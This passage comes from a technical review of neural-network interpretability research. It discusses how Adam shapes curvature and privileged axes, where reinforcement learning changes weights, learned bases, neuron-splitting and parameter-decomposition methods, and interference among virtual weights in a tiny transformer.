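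The inverse participation ratio measures how far an eigenvector $e$ of length 1 concentrates on single weights:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(e)=\sum_j e_j^4$$

The ratio is 1 if one weight accounts for the vector's entire length and $1/k$ if $k$ weights contribute equally. In the example, the rotation lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Unlike kurtosis measured in the residual stream, this ratio describes individual weights.

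In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) tracked how concentrated the leading Hessian eigenvector, the direction of sharpest curvature, was on individual weights. They trained a small fully connected network with three layers of weights on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, from five random starts. With Adam, the concentration ratio rose to about 0.1, as if around ten of the network's roughly 90,000 weights shared this direction equally. With SGD, it was about 0.0001, equivalent to some 10,000 weights. SAM, which runs SGD while seeking regions where small changes to the weights don't raise the error much, gave slightly higher ratios than SGD. SAM doesn't rescale weights separately, so this result fits the idea that separate rescaling concentrates the curvature.

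During training with Adam, the leading eigenvector turned until it had almost nothing in common with its earlier direction, but it stayed concentrated on a few weights, so the set of important weights is not fixed. This pattern did not hold when each step used all 60,000 training examples, and at small learning rates Adam did not concentrate the eigenvectors in the same way. Adam's formula is the same in those runs, so its dependence on the axes can't fully explain the concentration.

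These ratios also depend on how each unit's weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, but increases the curvature with respect to the incoming weights a millionfold. The leading eigenvector would then concentrate on that unit, whichever optimiser had trained the network. Adam may therefore have left the units with more unequal scales without making any of them more important to the output.

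### Where in the network the curvature lies

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, estimated how much of each eigenvector lies in each type of layer. Their network was a transformer with 150 million parameters, which they trained with Adam on three billion tokens:

| Part of the spectrum | Where the eigenvectors lie |
| --- | --- |
| Leading eigenvectors, batches of 1 or 64 | mostly the output matrix, which gives each token a score |
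| Extreme outliers, batches of 1,024 | the matrix that reads from the stream into the MLP hidden layer |
| The long tail | all types of layer, roughly in proportion to their number of weights |

They attribute the first row of the table to an alignment between the output matrix's Hessian and the standard coordinates, which would let Adam cancel the steep curvature completely when batches are large but only partly when they are small. This is an interpretation of the pattern, not a separate measurement. Alignment is plausible on the token side of the matrix because each row belongs to one token, and rotating the rows would mix tokens. Labels made the output axes of Baker's digit classifier special in the same way. The stream side has no such labels.

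They attribute the outliers to hidden units that are almost never active. Such a unit receives almost no gradient, so its average $v_i$ shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. If this is right, Adam creates some of the steep directions that line up with single units, as well as responding to existing ones.

There is no sign that the middle layers are special. Meterez and colleagues group their results by layer type, not depth, so the results can't confirm or rule out Baker's pattern. Marjankowska and colleagues show an eigenvector's entries by layer. Active entries in the last layer line up with active entries in the layer before it, but the paper gives no totals per layer.

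Maes and colleagues sampled rows of GPT-2's Hessian in the second and eighth blocks, which is the closest thing to a comparison by depth. In both blocks, entries linking two weights into the same neuron were much larger than the others. Rotating each neuron's incoming weights separately preserved this pattern, while a global rotation destroyed it. This could explain why only the global rotation slows Adam down. But the many small entries linking weights into different neurons together had more influence on how the gradient changes, so each neuron's weights aren't close to independent of the rest.

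### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

After learning to predict text, language models usually go through further training. In one form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks its answers. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the stored weights before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Between 36% and 92% of the weights were identical, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

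They then compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the model's 13th block, they divided the number of weights that two runs both changed by the number that at least one changed. This overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, while independent changes would have given 0.37 to 0.47. The changes formed stripes along the coordinates inside the heads, which are the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the attention output matrix.

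Part of the pattern comes from rounding. The weights were stored in a 16-bit format whose steps are coarser for larger numbers. A weight of 0.6 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.01 has to move by only 0.00003. Small weights did change more often than chance would predict, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. Rounding acts on each weight separately, so its effect, like Adam's, depends on the choice of coordinates.

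Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the optimiser's internal averages were stored more precisely. Reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, also left the leading singular values and vectors of the weight matrices almost unchanged. This finding doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the positions of the changed weights.

They also ran an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, they rotated the value coordinates in layer 25 without changing the function the model computes. In layer 20, they did this and also shuffled the heads. After training, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an unmodified run. The overlap fell to roughly chance in the two modified layers but stayed high in all the others.

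Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where reinforcement learning makes its changes. The experiment shows that the pattern is not tied to fixed positions in the file, but it would give the same result if training had made the same changes in rotated coordinates. If only the first of two value rows changes, by $\delta$, then after a 45-degree rotation the equivalent update changes both rows by $0.71\,\delta$, and the positions no longer match. Shuffling the heads also moves the changes to new positions. Zhu and colleagues describe no step that undoes the rotation or the shuffling before the comparison.

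One could separate the two explanations by rotating the full update back, including changes too small to survive rounding, and comparing it with the update from the unmodified run. With SGD and exact arithmetic, the two updates should be identical. The experiment used a variant of Adam, so they will probably differ, and the size of the difference would show how much the coordinates influenced what the model learned. This is essentially Singh's comparison, applied to values instead of queries and keys.

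### Coordinates that matter to the optimiser may still be unreadable

Even if Adam favours the native axes, those axes are not necessarily the ones to interpret. In Singh's rotated copies, the coordinates inside the heads were random at the start, and they changed the outcome only because Adam computes its steps along them. That process does not require a coordinate to respond to one recognisable property.

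High kurtosis isn't evidence that a coordinate has meaningful content. A residual stream coordinate that is very large for every input raises the kurtosis but carries no information about which input the model received. Showing that a coordinate has content requires a test like the one Bau and colleagues ran with visual concepts and random rotations.

Readable axes also do not require an optimiser that favours them, because an activation function can align features with units by itself. In Bird's autoencoders, activations lined up with the axes of tanh although the optimiser had no preferred axes. ResNet-50 trained almost as well when Adam worked in rotated coordinates, and Bau and colleagues found many interpretable units in convolutional image classifiers. This comparison is only suggestive, because their rotation test used networks other than ResNet-50.

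The residual stream has no activation function, so Adam is a more plausible source of any content its axes have. Adam could explain why the axes of separately trained Pythia models agreed slightly more as training went on, though that agreement is weak evidence that the axes have content. Testing this would require training pairs of models, one with Adam and one with scalar-Adam, to the same error and comparing how well single stream axes track linguistic features in each. If single axes tracked these features better than randomly rotated axes did under Adam, but not under scalar-Adam, then Adam's separate rescaling of each parameter's updates would be responsible for the content as well as the extreme values.

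## Learned bases and parameter decomposition

An optimiser or an activation function can make the native axes special without making them interpretable. Several researchers therefore assume that the native basis is the wrong one for interpretation and compute a replacement from the trained network. Baker made an informal attempt at this in 2022, searching for sparse rotations. Later methods either choose new axes for the activations or split the weights into parts that need not follow any axes.

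### Axes from activations and gradients

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted a description that stays the same across different sets of weights that compute the same function, and proposed the interaction basis. For a layer with activations $f$ and a network with outputs $y_k$, they compute two averages over the data:

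$$G=\operatorname{avg}\,ff^\top\qquad\qquad M=\operatorname{avg}\sum_k(\nabla_f\,y_k)(\nabla_f\,y_k)^\top$$

$G$ describes how active each direction is, and $M$ describes how strongly the outputs respond to it. The new axes come from two steps:

1. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $G$, drop the directions with no activity, and rescale the others so that all are equally active.
2. In these coordinates, rotate to the eigenvectors of $M$, drop the directions that don't affect the output, and rescale again.

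Suppose a layer has two units, $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose squares average 4 and 1 and whose product averages 0, and the output is $f_1+f_2$. After the first step, the coordinates are $f_1/2$ and $f_2$, and the gradient of the output is $(2,1)$. The second step reduces the two native units to one feature, $f_1+f_2$, by keeping only the direction along $(2,1)$. It drops the direction that corresponds to $4f_2-f_1$, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output.

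Applying any invertible matrix to the activations and undoing it before the next layer changes at most the signs of the interaction basis's axes, as long as no two eigenvalues of $M$ are equal. The first step removes any stretching, so the two versions can differ only by a rotation, and the eigenvectors of $M$ rotate with it. For linear changes of coordinates, this is the consistency Wentworth asked for. But the method also doesn't depend on which axes the activation function acts on. Even if single units were the best description of an MLP hidden layer, the interaction basis would consist of them only if they happened to be the eigenvectors in both steps.

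*The Local Interaction Basis*, from the same group, describes a version that takes less compute. This version uses gradients of the next layer's features instead of gradients of the final outputs, and works backwards from the last layer, whereas Baker worked forwards from the first. It stacks the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and uses that matrix's singular vectors as the new axes, so it needs no search.

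The Jacobian at any single input becomes diagonal if its singular vectors are used as the input and output bases. Even a 100 by 100 matrix of random noise would then have 9,900 zeros, so sparsity at one input would again not be evidence of structure. In general, no single choice of bases diagonalizes the Jacobians at many inputs, and the researchers describe their basis as a guess at the sparsest one.

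### Success in toy models, failure in language models

The researchers compared the local basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the directions of greatest variance. They measured sparsity by removing the weakest interactions between layers until performance dropped.

The local basis did best in small fully connected networks that classified photographs of animals and vehicles. It needed fewer interactions than PCA for every layer and all five seeds, and in one network 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the direction to its average value for the correct category, animal or vehicle, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Supplying the correct category should raise accuracy only if later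 layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the local basis always needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer, but across the MLP it did so in only three. It also left out more directions that had no effect on the output. These networks represent numbers in terms of frequencies, but the local basis's features were no more consistently tied to a single frequency than PCA's.

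In GPT2-small, the first four directions mostly encoded a token's position in the text. The researchers sampled other directions at random and found them hard to interpret, and PCA gave very similar results. In either basis, they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. They could remove slightly more with the local basis in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were noisy.

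Apollo Research, which produced both papers, called this mostly a negative result in a LessWrong summary. The derivation had deliberately assumed no superposition, meaning that each layer has at most as many features as dimensions. When a commenter asked whether saturated attention might have hidden some gradients, the reply was that gradients measured along a whole path of activations had given similar results, and that the more likely cause was a network with more features than dimensions.

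This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. They also used PCA as the baseline rather than the native basis or random rotations, so they don't show whether the local basis was more interpretable than single units.

### Splitting one neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the native neuron as the unit and split its weight vector into parts with different meanings. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text data. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the model's output matrix $U$, which gives one score per token, and measures the kurtosis of these scores. High kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

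Two findings suggest that kurtosis is informative. In Llama-2-7B, earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote a single concept, and the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, especially in the middle and final layers.

ROTATE looks for a nearby vector $v=wR$ with higher kurtosis by minimising

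$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The second part keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. After each search, the method hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

ROTATE searches over directions in the residual stream, one neuron at a time. $R$ is a single reflection, which can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. Nothing later undoes $R$, so the method doesn't rotate the network's coordinates, despite its name. Rotating the whole stream would change $w$ and $U$ together and leave every token score the same, so the kurtosis doesn't depend on the stream's native axes, though it does depend on the token axes and on the choice of neurons as units.

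Evidence has to come from how the neuron behaves on real text, because such a search could produce high kurtosis even if $U$ were random noise. For a random $U$ with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector pointing straight at one token would have a kurtosis of about 120, compared with 0 for a normal distribution.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For faithfulness, a language model described each channel and wrote examples that did or didn't fit the description. A channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more. For completeness, a language model saw a text that activates the neuron and had to pick the matching channel description out of five. The comparison method takes the sparse-autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights, and the table gives the better of its two variants:

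| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, sparse autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
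| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scores well above chance in every layer, but in three of the four layers, about half or more of the channels fail or nearly fail the faithfulness test. The test is also fairly lenient, since random channels pass it 17% to 25% of the time.

Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on others. This result partly follows from the method, because each text was assigned to the channel it aligned with most. The test on output weights is more convincing. Avrahamy and colleagues had the model turn a neuron's output vector into words, and removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

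In the reported experiments, ROTATE finds the same channels from different random starts and beats the random baseline in early, middle and late layers, with the largest gains in the middle and late ones. Because the restarts all use one trained model, they show that the search is stable, but not that separately trained networks contain the same channels.

### Writing the weights as a sum

The methods so far analyse activations or one neuron at a time. Parameter decomposition works on the parameter vector itself. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write it as a sum of components,

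$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C$$

where each component is as long as the full parameter vector and can involve weights from several neurons, heads or layers. They assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If a component implements a mechanism that an input doesn't need, removing it should leave the output for that input unchanged.

Superposition is less of an obstacle here, because there can be more components than axes. In the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon, the weight matrix equals the sum of five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. This sum separates the five features, which no rotation could do.

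Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components on three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality concerns the output. For each input, the method estimates from gradients how much each component matters, adds up only the most important ones, and compares the output of that partial network with the original's.
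- Simplicity penalises components that do too much. For the components active on an input, it adds up the singular values $\lambda$ of their matrices, each raised to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_{\text{active }c}\;\sum_{\text{layers }l}\;\sum_m\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

With $p=\tfrac12$, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, but 1.68 for a matrix with two singular values of 0.71, although both have the same Frobenius norm. The penalty therefore pushes each component towards low rank.

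Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they knew. It recovered features in superposition, separated the functions of a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and found functions spread over several layers, each time with a small error.

### From toy networks to a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces,

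$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^\top+\Delta$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that a piece reads from, $u_c$ is the direction it writes to, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. The paper likens this to a singular value decomposition that allows more pieces than the matrix has dimensions and chooses them by their effect on the output.

A second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece at every position in a text. Training then multiplies each piece by a factor $m_c$, anywhere from $g_c$ to 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. Training can therefore scale down a piece with importance 0 by any amount, or remove it, but has to keep a piece with importance 1 whole. Other losses keep the importances low, discourage pieces that are important on many inputs, and keep $\Delta$ small.

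Some of the factors are random, and others come from an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the combination that does the most damage. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss their effects. An adversary would expose the error by removing only one. The adversary is the main difference from earlier methods and gives adversarial parameter decomposition its name.

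The researchers decomposed all 24 matrices inside the layers and left out the embedding and output matrices. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position. Ordinary singular value decomposition would need up to 18,432 pieces for the same matrices, so the model overall needed fewer pieces than dimensions. One attention query matrix with 768 dimensions used 15 pieces.

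The first and last layers had 3,709 and 3,472 pieces in use, and the two middle layers had 848 and 1,943. This difference by depth doesn't help decide between CRG and Baker, because the number of pieces in a layer doesn't determine how much sparser a rotation would make the layer.

### How faithful the pieces are

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the loss when only some of the pieces are kept. It also translates each loss into the share of the original training computation at which the model had been equally good:

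| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each piece at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The important pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but their loss is only as low as the model's was about a tenth of the way through training. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a small increase in loss looks like a large setback on this measure.

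The adversary does much more damage. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original output (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) was 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces greatly changes the model's output. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

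Many pieces were easy to interpret. In the second layer's attention, one piece of the key weights responds to the word "it" and another to newlines. Most query and key pieces have nonzero weights in every head, which is weak evidence that they describe computations the heads share. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, a language model could pick out which of several texts didn't belong with a piece about as well as it could for ordinary transcoder features. The method used about the same number of pieces when the number allowed ranged from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones.

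These comparisons show that the pieces are competitive with other learned units. Measuring how much more readable the pieces are than native neurons or single weights would require running the same test on those neurons and weights.

### Which rotations leave the objectives unchanged

If the decomposition is to describe the network and not its storage format, rotating the network should rotate the components and change nothing else. One can check this from the losses, assuming that the components change in the same way as the weights:

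| Change to the network | Attribution-based objective | Adversarial objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function-preserving rotation of the stream or inside a head | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiplying a head's queries by $c$ and dividing its keys by $c$ | changed | unchanged except for the penalty on $\Delta$ |
| Rotation of an MLP hidden layer | changed | changed |
| Arbitrary rotation of the whole parameter vector | only faithfulness unchanged | only the penalty on $\Delta$ unchanged |

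The first row holds because rotating the rows or columns of a matrix preserves its singular values, its rank and the sum of its squared entries. The outputs also stay the same, even when some components are missing. In an MLP hidden layer, the activation function breaks this invariance, so both methods depend on the one basis that the architecture privileges. Rescaling preserves rank but changes singular values, so it affects only the attribution-based simplicity loss and the terms that compare weights directly.

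The last row shows that neither method treats parameter space as an ordinary vector space. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

whose weights, listed as a vector, are $(1,0,0,0)$. Some rotation of four-dimensional space turns this vector into $(0.71,0,0,0.71)$, which is a matrix of rank two. A rank-one piece is therefore simple only relative to the way the architecture arranges weights into matrices.

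For the same reason, layers remain privileged. Braun and colleagues list "Improving layer non-privileging" among the next steps for their method. Their simplicity loss sums a separate term for each layer, so with $p=\tfrac12$ a rank-one component of length 1 has a loss of 1 if it lies in one layer and 1.68 if it is divided equally between two. The adversarial method privileges layers more strongly, since each of its pieces belongs to a single matrix. Researchers can group pieces into larger components afterwards, but the method's developers rarely did so.

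If rotating a network's parameters leaves the decomposition objective unchanged, the objective has the same minima in both coordinate systems, but Adam might still reach different minima for the original and rotated networks. Running the decomposition on both would show whether this matters in practice.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

If researchers found the right units, they might hope to understand the network directly from the weights between them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated how strongly each token, position and feature affects the features and outputs it connects to.

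They call these connections virtual weights. If the network represents token $i$ as the vector $e_i$ and computes the score for token $j$ with the vector $u_j$, the direct virtual weight between them is $u_j^\top e_i$. Rotating the residual stream changes both vectors but not their product, so virtual weights don't depend on the stream's native axes. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times its number of stored weights.

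This expansion produces a table of 16.8 million virtual weights, connecting 4,096 tokens to 4,096 outputs. Because every connection passes through a stream with 256 dimensions, the table has only about 2 million free parameters. Training therefore can't set each entry separately, and making some connections strong makes others strong by accident. Turner and colleagues use "interference" to mean virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

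For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Tokens are already readable units, so badly chosen features can't explain this.

Turner and colleagues looked for such weights using two measures. Effectiveness is how much a virtual weight changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes, so size was a poor guide to helpfulness. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

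That still leaves about 50 million virtual weights for a single-layer model. The researchers estimated from a random sample that nearly half of all virtual weights help at least slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.4% of them, but that is still about 8 million, more than the original model has. The researchers suspect that a better basis, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would be sparser.

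The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a larger or better-trained one might have a different share of interference. But any network that connects many units through a narrow stream has the same shortage of free parameters. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces that parameter decomposition finds, because multiplying one piece's output direction by a later piece's input direction also gives a virtual weight. A large product would mean that the two pieces can interact, but only tests on real text would show whether they do.
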